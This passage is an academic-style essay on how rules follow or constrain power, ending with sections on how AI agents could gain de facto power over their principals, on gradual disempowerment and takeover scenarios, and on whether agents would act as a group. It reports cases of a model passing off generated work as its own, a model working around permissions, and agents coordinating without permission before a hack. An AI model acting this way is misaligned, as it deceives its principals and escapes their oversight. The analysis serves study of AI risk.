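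An order of this kind gives a declining state less reason to start a preventive war. If its rival prefers to keep most of the rules, the declining state will lose less in the peace that follows than the shift in power alone would suggest. But the rival's preferences can change as it grows stronger, and the order doesn't guarantee that they won't. Scholars also disagree about what China wants now. Chan thinks it has mostly accepted existing rules. Rhamey objects that the order includes democracy and human rights, which China's government does not accept. Both could be right, since a state can want open markets while rejecting democracy and human rights.

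Ikenberry's article was about a rising challenger, but Chan argues that the United States has itself often tried to revise the order it leads. From 2017 the American government blocked appointments to the appeals body of the World Trade Organization. By December 2019 the body had too few members to hear new cases. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, and its withdrawal from the World Health Organization took effect the same month. None of these actions resulted from a victory by China. Power transition theory does not account for them, because it assumes that the dominant state is satisfied with the existing order.

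In 2020 China, the European Union and other governments set up a temporary replacement for the appeals body, and Britain joined in 2025. The replacement's rulings bind only the governments that have joined it, and the United States has not.

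## When rules bind the stronger side

The claim that rules follow power can be tested only if we measure power separately from who gets the rules they want. France, for example, has kept its permanent seat on the Security Council although Germany, Japan and India now have larger economies. If we treat the seat itself as proof that France is stronger than its economy suggests, the claim becomes true by definition.

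### Measuring power in advance

Several studies avoid this problem by measuring power separately from the outcome. Jha measured access to wealth from trade by politicians' overseas shares, and Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson measured it by coastlines. Castañeda Dower and colleagues measured organisation by earlier peasant unrest, and Raster measured labour scarcity by plague deaths. Arms are probably the easiest kind of power to count, but none of these studies relies on them.

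Measures like these make the claim testable, and its simplest version, that a group with more de facto power always gets better rules, is false. Russian peasants got fewer seats where they had rebelled more often, and Estonian serfs owed more labour where they had become scarcer. A useful theory therefore has to specify when more power leads to better rules.

But these measures don't show what the stronger side wanted. A landlord who leaves his tenants alone may be obeying the law or may have no wish to evict them.

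### Rules as signals

Rules can also create power. Suppose a king has strength 6, and two groups of subjects, barons and townspeople, have strength 4 each. Together they can defeat him, by 8 to 6, but neither can do it alone. The king wants to take 3 from each group. Resisting costs a group 1, and he takes nothing if both resist. The barons then face these losses:

| | Townspeople resist | Townspeople stand aside |
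|---|---|---|
| Barons resist | 1 | 4 |
| Barons stand aside | 3 | 3 |

The barons and the townspeople each do best to resist if they expect the other group to resist, and to stay at home if they don't. The king may therefore take 6 or nothing under the same distribution of strength, depending on what each group expects of the other.

A written rule, such as a ban on taxes without the consent of a council, can settle those expectations. It gives both groups the same signal to resist, without adding soldiers to either side. If the king expects them to resist, he won't collect the tax. The rule is then self-enforcing, meaning that every party able to break it prefers to keep it, given what it expects the others to do. Weingast (1997) uses this kind of model in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* to explain why officials respect citizens' rights. Lassalle had observed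 that the Prussian nation was stronger than the army but rarely united, and in Weingast's model a constitution is one thing that can unite such a nation.

The king does better by robbing only the barons and sharing the proceeds with the townspeople. If he gives the townspeople all 3, they gain 4 this year by standing aside, because they also save the 1 they would have lost by resisting. Suppose they expect him to take 3 from them in every later year, because the barons would no longer help them. They still side with the barons if they value each year at more than 4/7 (about 0.57) of the year before. But if they believe the king will go on favouring them, they have no selfish reason to resist. Weingast argues that citizens find it hard to solve such unequal problems by themselves.

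English barons forced King John to grant Magna Carta, a charter of liberties, in June 1215. Leeson and Suarez (2016), in *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, argue that a self-enforcing charter must set clear and public limits, leave both the ruler and his subjects better off than fighting would, and benefit every group whose help a rebellion would need. John broke the 1215 charter within 90 days. It let a committee of 25 barons seize his castles until he corrected any abuse, so he had little to lose by fighting. His son Henry III reissued the charter without this clause in 1225, in return for a tax, and that version lasted. Two versions of one charter are a small test, however, and Henry was also less able to refuse because he was a teenager who needed money for a war in France.

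The political philosopher Russell Hardin rejected the usual comparison of a constitution to a contract because no outside authority enforces a constitution. In *Social Yes; Contract No*, Hardin (2014) argues that people mostly go along with a constitution because this serves them better than trying to change it, whether or not they ever agreed to it. Driving on one side of the road works in a similar way. When Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right in 1967, everyone had to switch at the same time, because a driver who switched early would have risked a crash and gained nothing.

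The economist Kaushik Basu takes this reasoning furthest in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018). Economists often model a law as a change in people's incentives, such as a fine for speeding. Basu objects that a law is only ink on paper, and that the police officer who collects the fine is also choosing what to do. She collects it because she expects trouble from her superiors if she doesn't, and they have similar reasons for enforcing the law. If everyone ignored a new law, no one's incentives would change. A law can therefore only steer people towards behaviour they could have sustained without it.

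Basu's argument limits what the coordination objection can prove. If the barons and the townspeople had strength 2 each, the king would beat them even if they acted together, and no charter could restrain him. Rules can help select one of the outcomes that de facto power makes possible. That selection can matter a great deal, as the example with strengths of 4 shows, but a rule can't protect people whose combined strength is too small.

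Some rules make better signals than others. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, model a society with no central enforcer, where ordinary people punish offenders by refusing to deal with them. In the model, this works only if the rules are clear, open and stable and apply to everyone, because otherwise people disagree about whom to punish. England's declaration of 1689 partly met these conditions. It listed illegal royal acts, such as suspending laws or raising taxes without Parliament's consent, but did not specify what should happen if a king committed one.

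### Why election losers comply

A party that loses an election has to let its opponents govern, and an incumbent who loses also has to hand over the police and the army. Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, imagines a country that chooses its government by tossing a coin. The losers would gain in the short run by rebelling, but they may do better to wait for the next toss if their chance of winning it is good enough. The winners may also prefer risking a later toss to provoking a war by cancelling it.

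Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, turns the idea into a formula. Let q be a party's chance of winning a fight for permanent power, and let α be the share of the country's wealth that the fight would destroy. The party prefers elections if its chance of winning each one is at least:

(1 − α) × q

Suppose the rich had a 90 per cent chance of winning a civil war. If the war destroyed a fifth of the country's wealth, they would accept elections only if they expected to win at least 72 per cent of them. If it destroyed three fifths, that threshold would fall to 36 per cent. The rules can therefore depart further from the balance of force when fighting is more destructive.

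This fits Przeworski's data on democracies in the second half of the twentieth century. A democracy with an income per head below $1,000 a year (in 1985 dollars, adjusted for prices) had an expected life of about eight years, and one between $1,000 and $2,000 about eighteen. No democracy had fallen in a country with an income per head above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1976. *Democracy as an equilibrium* (Przeworski 2005) argues that people in rich countries have too much to lose from turning against democracy. Democracies were also more likely to fall when one party held more than two thirds of the seats in the legislature, which suggests that losers need a realistic chance of returning to power.

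Przeworski adds that a vote lets each side estimate how a fight would go, since the larger side would usually win if everyone were equally strong. That estimate becomes unreliable once professionals with special equipment do the fighting.

Fearon thinks this account doesn't explain the purpose of elections. If parties only need to take turns, flipping a coin would cost less. If the threat of revolt is enough to make a ruler hold elections, it should also be enough to make her govern well without them. He answers that citizens can't easily tell when to revolt. In his model, a ruler divides a sum of money among many citizens, and a certain number of protesters can remove her. If each citizen sees only his own share, and small protests go unnoticed, nobody knows whether others have a grievance too, so the ruler keeps everything. If elections are possible, she may have to share as much as she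 would if everyone could see every payment.

Elections help people coordinate resistance in two ways. Everyone knows when the next one is due, so cancelling it is a public signal to resist. The result also shows how many people are dissatisfied, and a ruler who loses but stays in office gives another signal. In Serbia in September 2000, Slobodan Milošević lost the first round of the presidential election and tried to force a second. Serbs had complained about him for years, but the election gave them a common reason to act on a particular date. On 5 October hundreds of thousands of people gathered in Belgrade, the police mostly held back, and he conceded the next day. A ruler who rigs an election subtly gives a less obvious signal, a problem that Fearon discusses only informally.

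### Rules that outlast their backing

A rule can also survive for a while after the people who wanted it have lost power, because changing it is difficult. The political scientist Paul Pierson explained this in 2000 through increasing returns, where each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive. Suppose an urn contains one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this hundreds of times. The share of red balls settles, but it could settle almost anywhere, and the first few draws influence the result most.

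Institutions persist in this way when they cost a lot to set up and people learn skills or make plans that depend on them. American workers pay taxes that fund the pensions of current retirees. If the government let workers put that money into private accounts, someone would still have to fund those pensions, so one generation would pay twice. In 2005 President George W. Bush proposed a partial switch. His party controlled both houses of Congress, but the plan never came to a vote. Pierson argues that politics is especially prone to such persistence, because politicians rarely stay in office long enough to benefit from costly reforms and many political rules are deliberately hard to change.

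A majority may also dislike a rule but disagree about what should replace it. French voters elected a National Assembly with a monarchist majority in 1871, soon after the fall of Napoleon III. The monarchists were divided between two rival royal families, and the leading claimant refused to accept the tricolour flag. They never restored the monarchy. In January 1875 the Assembly approved by one vote an article establishing a republican presidency, and the republic lasted until 1940. The monarchists had enough votes to choose a king but could not act together, much like the two groups of subjects in the earlier example.

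Acemoglu and colleagues, in their 2020 review of institutional change, show how a rule can survive even when those in power would prefer a modest reform, because they fear what further changes might follow. For example, many Americans who want a particular constitutional amendment oppose calling a convention to pass it, because they worry that the delegates would also rewrite other clauses.

These costs usually delay change rather than prevent it, and a rule that blocks small changes can make a larger break more likely. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, every state had to approve an amendment. In 1781 Congress asked for the right to charge a 5 per cent duty on imports, and Rhode Island effectively blocked the proposal. In 1787 a convention abandoned the Articles and wrote a new constitution that needed the approval of only nine of the thirteen states to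 take effect. Mittal, Rakove and Weingast (2010), in *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences*, suggest that the convention might not have happened if a single earlier amendment had passed.

Most national constitutions have survived for less than two decades, according to Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast's *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (2015). They argue that lasting constitutions give citizens clear signals for resisting officials and reduce what ordinary people and elites stand to lose in politics, so fewer people find a fight worthwhile.

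### Why armies usually obey

Armies are the hardest case for the claim that rules follow power. They are organised and have most of a country's weapons, and the politicians who control their pay and budgets could not stop them by force. Yet in most countries, as Przeworski puts it, "People who have guns obey those without them." The underlying problem, described in *The Civil-military Problematique* (Feaver, 1996), is that a country needs an army strong enough to carry out any government order but obedient enough to do only what the government has authorised.

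Armies do not always obey. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Soldiers have overthrown governments in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon since 2020. Civilians may not be in charge even where there is no coup, because a government that fears its generals may give them whatever they want in advance. *Civilian Control of the Military* notes that scholars disagree about how to measure civilian control. Still, many armies have accepted budget cuts, defeat in war and presidents they disliked without trying to seize power.

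One explanation is that officers believe they ought to obey. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington recommended giving officers wide freedom in military matters so that they would develop a professional ethic and stay out of politics. The sociologist Morris Janowitz preferred to keep them closely tied to civilian society. Values seem to have mattered at Newburgh, New York, in March 1783. The American army's officers had gone unpaid for months, and an anonymous letter urged them to defy Congress, which had no other force to protect it. George Washington spoke to them, and they voted to remain loyal. But that June, several hundred other unpaid soldiers surrounded the building where Congress met, and its members fled to New Jersey.

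Values of this kind explain why officers in an old democracy may never consider a coup, even when they could probably carry one out. They don't explain Chile, where the army had a reputation for professionalism and had mostly stayed out of politics for forty years before the 1973 coup. Officers who feel loyal to the nation may decide that the government is endangering it. The explanation also becomes circular if we call officers professional only as long as they obey. Feaver finds neither Huntington's theory nor Janowitz's attractive for the period after the Cold War.

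Another explanation is that an army is rarely one actor. Officers who join a failed coup may face execution, so each wants to know what the others will do. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that plotters succeed by making their victory look inevitable, which is why they try to capture the broadcasting station early.

On 23 February 1981, about 200 Spanish civil guards stormed parliament and took its members hostage, and a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. Several other commanders waited to see what would happen. King Juan Carlos telephoned them, then appeared on television in uniform shortly after one in the morning and ordered the army to defend the constitution. The coup collapsed within hours. The king had no forces other than the army whose loyalty was in doubt. His constitutional position as commander-in-chief helped because it led hesitant officers to expect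 one another to follow him. This is probably the clearest example here of de jure power creating de facto power.

Many rulers deliberately divide their armed forces. Saudi Arabia, for example, has a National Guard separate from its regular army. Erica De Bruin studied 110 countries between 1960 and 2010 and found that coups were more likely to fail where such rival forces existed. But creating a new one raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, perhaps because the army saw that it was about to lose its advantage. Dividing the forces is therefore a better explanation for the failure of coups than for the rarity of attempts.

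Governments can also pay soldiers well and watch them closely. In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver compares civilians to an employer who can't see everything his staff do. Officers do as they're told when they expect civilians to notice and punish disobedience. That expectation explains much of their everyday behaviour, such as whether they carry out an unpopular policy or quietly delay it. In April 1951 President Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who had publicly challenged his policy in Korea, and MacArthur went home. But the punishment worked only because everyone else in the army took orders from his successor, so monitoring can't explain why the army as a whole obeys.

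Pay has a similar weakness. Soldiers who obey for money may ask for more or accept a better offer. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard murdered Pertinax, the Roman emperor it was supposed to protect, and sold the throne to a rich senator for 25,000 sesterces per guardsman. When another general marched on Rome two months later, the guards abandoned the senator.

### How weaker groups have kept their rights

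Officers who obey civilians are often protecting a rule they value themselves, since a country where one general can seize power is dangerous for all the other generals. Weaker groups have kept their rights most reliably when stronger groups needed the same rule to deal with each other. A pensioner could not defend her small bank account on her own, but large investors rely on the same property law and would be alarmed if a bank could keep her money. AI agents might have a similar reason to preserve human property law. Ertürk (2019), in *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, argues that elites need a state strong enough to punish cheats among them, but must also deter it from abusing that strength.

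A weak group is in more danger when its rights come from a rule that protects nobody else. In 1201 King John confirmed a charter that let England's Jews hold land, own movable property and travel freely. Edward I expelled them in 1290. Leeson and Suarez point out that the charter benefited only the Jewish community, so no other group had a reason to resist when the king broke it. By contrast, Magna Carta made promises to barons, knights and the city of London.

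Rivalry among stronger parties can also protect a weak one. In 1839 the European powers promised to respect Belgium's neutrality, mainly because none of them wanted another to control its coast and roads. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain signed treaties with both, promising to help defend Belgium against whichever invaded it. Neither invaded. In 1914 Germany decided that a quick route into France was worth the risk of war with Britain, and it invaded Belgium. The promise had held for 75 years, but Belgium had little control over the rivalries that protected it. English peasants after the Black Death benefited from a less formal rivalry, because landowners who were short of workers hired peasants who had run away from other landowners.

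A few weak groups can't offer or threaten anything. Infants can't vote, fight or withhold their work, and no adult will ever be an infant again, but adults pass laws to protect them and mostly obey those laws. People care about fairness as well as their own interests. Hadfield and Weingast review experiments in many cultures in which people shared money fairly, or gave up some of their own to punish those who didn't. They also cite work by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others, who found that people are more likely to obey laws they think treat them fairly.

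It is less clear how far such norms would restrain someone with a lot to gain from breaking a rule. Przeworski wrote that he knew of no evidence that taking part in an election makes people more willing to accept the result. In his best-known study, Tyler asked Chicago residents, who were all much weaker than the government whose laws they were obeying, about offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting.

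## How AI agents could come to hold de facto power

AI agents today are in much the same position as the Chicago residents Tyler interviewed, because the people who run them can change them or switch them off. That could remain true even if agents became very good at their work or received wide powers to act. A bookkeeper's skill with figures is a capability, and her employer's permission to pay bills of up to £5,000 is delegated authority. If nobody else understands the accounts, she can also insist on a pay rise, because firing her would leave the firm unable to pay its suppliers. Only this last advantage is power she could use against her principal, the person or organisation she acts for.

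Delegated authority is a kind of de jure power, since the principal grants it and can withdraw it. An agent has de facto power over its principal if withdrawing that authority would be very damaging or wouldn't work, and if the agent can act against instructions. A town depends on its water pump, but the pump has no power over the town because it can't use that dependence to bargain. Similarly, if an indispensable AI system always follows its operator's instructions, the operator has the power.

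Suppose an agent does work worth 100 a month to a firm and costs 10. If another company's agent would do the same work for 12, losing the first agent costs the firm only 2 a month. If there is no other agent and the firm has dismissed the staff who used to do the work, losing the same agent, with the same capabilities, costs 90 a month until the firm can hire people again.

| Source of power | What the principal delegates | What would count as evidence of power against the principal |
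|---|---|---|
| Work | A job | Stopping the agent causes lasting losses, because neither people nor other agents can take over |
| Information | Searching, summarising and reporting | The agent can mislead the principal, who has no other way to check |
| Accounts and infrastructure | Permission to log in and make changes | The agent keeps its access after the principal tries to withdraw it |
| Persuasion | Advising users or writing campaigns | People side with the agent against its principal |
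| Wealth | Spending the principal's money | The agent controls money that the principal can't freeze or recover |

### Work and code

The best measure of how much paid work agents can do is *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tested them on 240 projects, most of them from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the client's brief and files. Trained evaluators compared its work with the professional's and counted it as a success only if a reasonable client would have accepted it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

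By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 21.3 per cent for the company's Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the July tests, agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They took minutes to do coding that would take a person hours, but they still could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

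Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and projects that required dealing with other people, so these figures don't mean that agents can do two fifths of all jobs. The index also measures capability rather than power. A professional had already finished every project in it, so a client whose agent refused the work could hire a person instead.

Interruptions would be better evidence of dependence. When an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, became unavailable, Anthropic apologised to its customers for the disruption and later restored access. A researcher could measure how much those customers depended on the model by checking how much of their work stopped and how quickly they switched to other models or their own staff.

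At the leading AI companies, agents write most of the code. *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes Over 80% of Its Own Production Code* (VibecodedThis) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's finance chief has since put the share at "90%-plus", according to TechSpot. The evidence for OpenAI is more anecdotal. Fortune (2026) reported in January that one OpenAI researcher no longer wrote any of his own code.

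Agents are spreading quickly outside these companies too. Amplifying (2026) tracks public pull requests (proposed changes to software). In late November 2026, about 1.9 million a week carried the marker of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, up from 18,800 a week the previous December.

Writing a large share of the code gives agents power only if engineers can't understand and repair it without them. A compiler, the program that translates an engineer's code into instructions for a machine, produces almost all machine code, but people don't regard it as powerful. Engineers may gradually lose the ability to work without agents. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect people and firms to invest less in skills that they think AI will soon replace. Agents could therefore become harder to replace even if they stopped improving, because people would be less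 able to do the work themselves.

### Information, access and persuasion

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (*The Digital Gorilla*, 2026) think that AI's power is most obvious today in what people know and how they interpret it. They count an AI system as an actor in its own right if others have to plan around its outputs and can't easily bypass or override them. One of their examples is the algorithm that the British government used to assign grades in 2020, when school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It marked down students at disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government dropped it and used teachers' assessments. The algorithm had a great deal of authority over students but no power to resist the government. It meets part of their definition but not the condition in the table above.

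A principal may find it harder to overrule an agent that is also the main source of information about its own work. One project in the Remote Labor Index asked for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture that it had made with an image generator, alongside a crude model that could not have produced it. A client would have had to open the model to notice. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, which accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators accepted 6.25 per cent. Someone who relies on one AI system to check another may therefore badly overestimate the quality of the work. These results show how a principal can lose the ability to check an agent's work, though they aren't evidence that the agent wanted power.

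Access is easier to observe. Fraud-detection systems already freeze bank accounts, and automated benefit systems approve or refuse payments without a person reviewing each case. The bank or agency can normally withdraw this authority by changing a password or a permission. Anthropic has reported that a model worked around its permissions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs the company monitored. An agent would have more lasting power if it had copied passwords or opened accounts that its principal didn't know about.

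Revoking access can also be technically easy but very disruptive. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that organisations redesign their procedures around an AI system, train staff to work with it and build other software that assumes it will keep running. A hospital that has done all this can switch the system off in a minute but may need a year to learn to work without it.

Persuasion would let an agent draw on other people's power. When an agent writes advertisements for a politician, any influence belongs mainly to the politician. The more relevant question is whether people would side with an AI system against the company that runs it. In August 2025 OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users complained, some because they had become attached to it, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days, then retired it the following February. The users acted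 for their own reasons and only delayed the removal, but their attachment did affect what the company did. Experiments that measure whether an agent can get people to act against its principal's wishes, and whether the effect lasts, would provide stronger evidence.

### Money

Some consumer agents can now buy things through accounts that their users connect. This gives an agent a budget but not wealth, because the user can cut off its access to the money. When an agent completes a freelance project, the client pays whoever runs the agent. English merchants, by contrast, owned their profits and could spend them on a war against the king.

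An agent could get closer to ownership with cryptocurrency, since anyone who has the secret key to a digital wallet can spend what is in it. It could also work through a company whose human directors sign whatever it proposes. The directors would still own the money, but the agent would make most of the decisions about it. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision and what fraction of major corporate decisions they make. They would also measure AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital. These figures would mostly measure delegated authority. Determining whether an agent had wealth of its own would also require knowing who could stop it from spending.

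### Institutions that stop needing people

People could lose power even if no single agent could resist its principal. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people reasonably well because they needed people's cooperation. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Voting and consumer choice also help, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it.

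Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems become cheaper or better than people at most kinds of work, including management, policing and administration.
2. Firms and governments that keep people in charge lose ground to competitors that don't.
3. Wages and taxes on wages shrink, and soldiers and officials become easier to replace, so strikes, tax resistance and refusals to obey orders lose their force.
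4. Firms and governments then have less reason to give people what they want, and can use their influence to weaken the remaining protections.

AI has the opposite effect to the Black Death, since it makes labour abundant and may leave workers with nowhere better to go. It could also remove the threat of revolt, which is what leads elites to extend the vote in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. A government with automated police and soldiers would not have to worry about them refusing to fire on a crowd. Acemoglu and Robinson assumed that nobody could take the vote back, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that doing so would become easier.

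The decline need not be steady. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national output for over a century. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first as AI takes over tasks, because the work that only people can do becomes more valuable, but they collapse before AI has taken over everything. Workers in the last unautomated jobs might have unusual bargaining power for a while, just as a few dockers can close a port if nobody else can do their job. High wages would therefore be weak evidence that people were keeping their power.

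Redistribution could protect people's incomes but leave them politically weaker. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a pension, citizens depend on a government that no longer needs their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live off oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. The comparison has limits, since Norway has plenty of oil and has remained a democracy, though it was already democratic when it found the oil and still taxes its citizens heavily. The strength of a country's institutions before the change begins may therefore matter a great deal.

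Timing is another weakness. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose power. But people who are losing their jobs can still vote, and for some time they can also strike, so they might slow the process before they become too weak to do so. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that each country and company would fear falling behind if it slowed down alone. This is a collective action problem, and neither side can settle in advance whether people would overcome it.

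### Owners, configurers and states

Many economists would object that this power doesn't go to AI systems. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, calls the problem "Humans vs Humans". In his scenario, a few companies control much of the world's capacity for intellectual work. They could cut a country off from their systems, which would have the effect of a national strike. Elites with AI and robots would no longer need an educated or healthy population, so they would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and little reason to pay for a basic income. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

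Part of Carvalho's scenario depends on how easily competitors can catch up, and the labour index offers some evidence that they can. Anthropic's best model completed 15.8 per cent of projects in July 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had passed it by November. But Anthropic's newest model was well ahead again by then, and a market with two or three leaders is still very concentrated. Strong competition wouldn't remove the rest of the danger, because elites could stop needing other people's work even if dozens of companies sold AI.

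Power could also go to the people who configure agents, who aren't always the agents' owners. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that agents move power within an organisation to whoever sets their objectives, decides what they may do and controls the records the agents use to check their own authority. Suppose a company lets an agent approve discounts. The sales director may be formally in charge of them, but the engineer who sets the agent's limits now decides which customers get one. Shariff recommends that someone independent of the technology department audit these choices. He has not yet tested his framework in an organisation.

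His argument assumes that an agent has no interest in power for its own sake, which makes it "a perfect instrument" for whoever controls it. That assumption seems reasonable for an agent that approves discounts, but it would fail if training gave agents goals that nobody had intended. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, gives the standard reason for concern. Money and influence are useful for almost any goal, so an agent that pursues goals may try to acquire them even if nobody asked it to. Bales doubts that AI will seek power without limit. The disagreement is partly about how well developers can control which goals their systems pursue.

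Competition could weaken the owners as well. A board of directors might have the legal right to switch off the agents running its company but go bankrupt within a week if it did. The board would then have de jure power but little de facto power. In Carvalho's account, owners can use AI to dominate everyone else, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account, owners may have to hand over more and more decisions to stay in business. Both could happen, with a dominant company keeping real control while its smaller competitors lose theirs.

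AI may also shift power toward or away from governments. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that liberty survives in a narrow corridor, where the state and society are both strong enough to restrain each other. Very capable AI could push a country out of this corridor by giving the state much greater powers of surveillance and control, or by strengthening private groups so much that the state can no longer govern them. In the second case, the state would struggle to enforce even an excellent law on AI agents.

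In all these accounts someone loses power, but AI doesn't always gain it. Bales argues that AI systems gaining power and humans losing it are separate claims, and that people often argue for the first and take the second for granted. He distinguishes three kinds of loss. Under domination, AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people. Under incapacitation, people can no longer build good lives, for instance because they can't get food or form relationships. Under disenfranchisement, humanity has no influence over how civilisation develops.

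These losses can occur separately. People could live comfortably and still have no say in the future, as in the milder version of gradual disempowerment. An AI system could also have authority over people without disempowering them, just as a basketball coach decides how the team trains with the players' consent and for their benefit. If a few owners took over, most people would lose their influence, but humanity as a whole would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because some humans would still be deciding. Bales concludes that the most radical losses would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and he considers the case for expecting this speculative.

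## Whether AI agents would act as a political group

Even if many AI agents held some de facto power, they would not necessarily use it together. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory is about groups, and a thousand agents working for a thousand rival companies may be no more of a group than a thousand lawyers. English villeins improved their position after the Black Death by leaving their manors individually for better places. An agent usually can't leave the company that runs it, so agents that wanted different rules would probably have to act together.

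### What makes a political group

Marx distinguished between people who share an economic position and people who act on it together. In *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852), he described millions of French smallholders who lived in much the same way but worked their own plots and had little contact with one another. They were a class in the sense that their interests set them apart from other classes, but they had no organisation and looked to Louis-Napoleon to represent them. Marx expected more of factory workers, because industry brought them together in one place and they learned to organise through disputes over wages. Later writers call a group that only shares a position a class in itself, and a group that also acts together a class for itself.

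The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that contact and a common interest are still not enough for a group to act, because members can benefit without contributing. This collective action problem is easier for small groups to overcome. Suppose a new rule would cost an industry 100 million a year, and lobbying could stop it for 10 million. A company with a third of the market would save about 33 million, so it would pay for all the lobbying itself if it had to. If a million customers would each gain 100 from the rule, none of them has a reason to spend much defending it. Olson thought large groups needed either compulsion or some benefit that only contributors receive.

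In *Making Sense of Marx* (1985), Jon Elster defines class consciousness as a class's ability to overcome free-riding in pursuit of its interests. This definition suits AI agents fairly well because it concerns what a group can do, regardless of what its members feel.

Together these writers suggest four tests:

1. The members share a lasting interest that conflicts with another group's.
2. They know that they share it.
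3. They can communicate and agree on what to do.
4. They can stop members from leaving the work to others.

A shared interest is the hardest condition for AI agents to meet. Workers have one because they all live off wages, which employers would like to keep low. Agents earn no wages and own no property. Two copies of the same model might represent a landlord and a tenant in the same dispute, and they would be on opposite sides if each served its client faithfully. Agents could share an interest in avoiding shutdown or keeping access to computing power, but only if they had goals of their own that staying on or having that access would help them achieve.

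Such an interest might not last either. Many agents stop existing, in any practical sense, when their task ends, and a developer can replace them with a new model with different goals. An AI company can also try to train an interest out of its agents, which an employer can't do with workers who want higher wages. *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that after a group of OpenAI's agents organised without permission in July 2026, the company planned new training to make models distrust instructions from other agents outside approved channels. This kind of remedy depends on the developer noticing the problem and on the training having the intended effect.

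Agents do better on awareness and communication. Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, so a copy can predict another's behaviour by considering what it would do itself. Agents can also exchange long reports in seconds. But an agent can't easily tell whether a message came from a copy, a different model or a person. Operators can also read or block the messages.

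### Whether models favour other models

If agents already preferred one another to people, they would have something like the beginnings of a group identity. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had one description by a person and one by a language model. A model saw each pair in both orders and chose which product, paper or film it would recommend. The five models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5, all now old. Human research assistants made the same choices for the texts by the two GPT models, without knowing who had written what.

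| Author of the AI text | Item | Models chose the AI text | People chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 78% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 70% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 60% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 56% | 57% |

The models chose AI-written text more often than people did in every comparison but the last. The human figures come from only 13 assistants, six for each kind of item, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Replying to critics, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (*Reply to Yu et al*, 2025) note that the human-written descriptions were real ones, and that experts typically write product descriptions and abstracts. That makes it less likely that the models were simply rejecting bad writing.

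Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the same data to test whether models favour their own work. He adjusted for how attractive each author's text was to all the models and how much each model liked AI text in general. On average, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The test would probably have detected a preference of 3.4 points or more. The two OpenAI models did not favour each other either.

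These results suggest that the models prefer the same kind of prose, but not necessarily that they recognise one another as a group. A reader can prefer tabloids to broadsheets without feeling solidarity with tabloid journalists. The bias could still harm people who write without AI.

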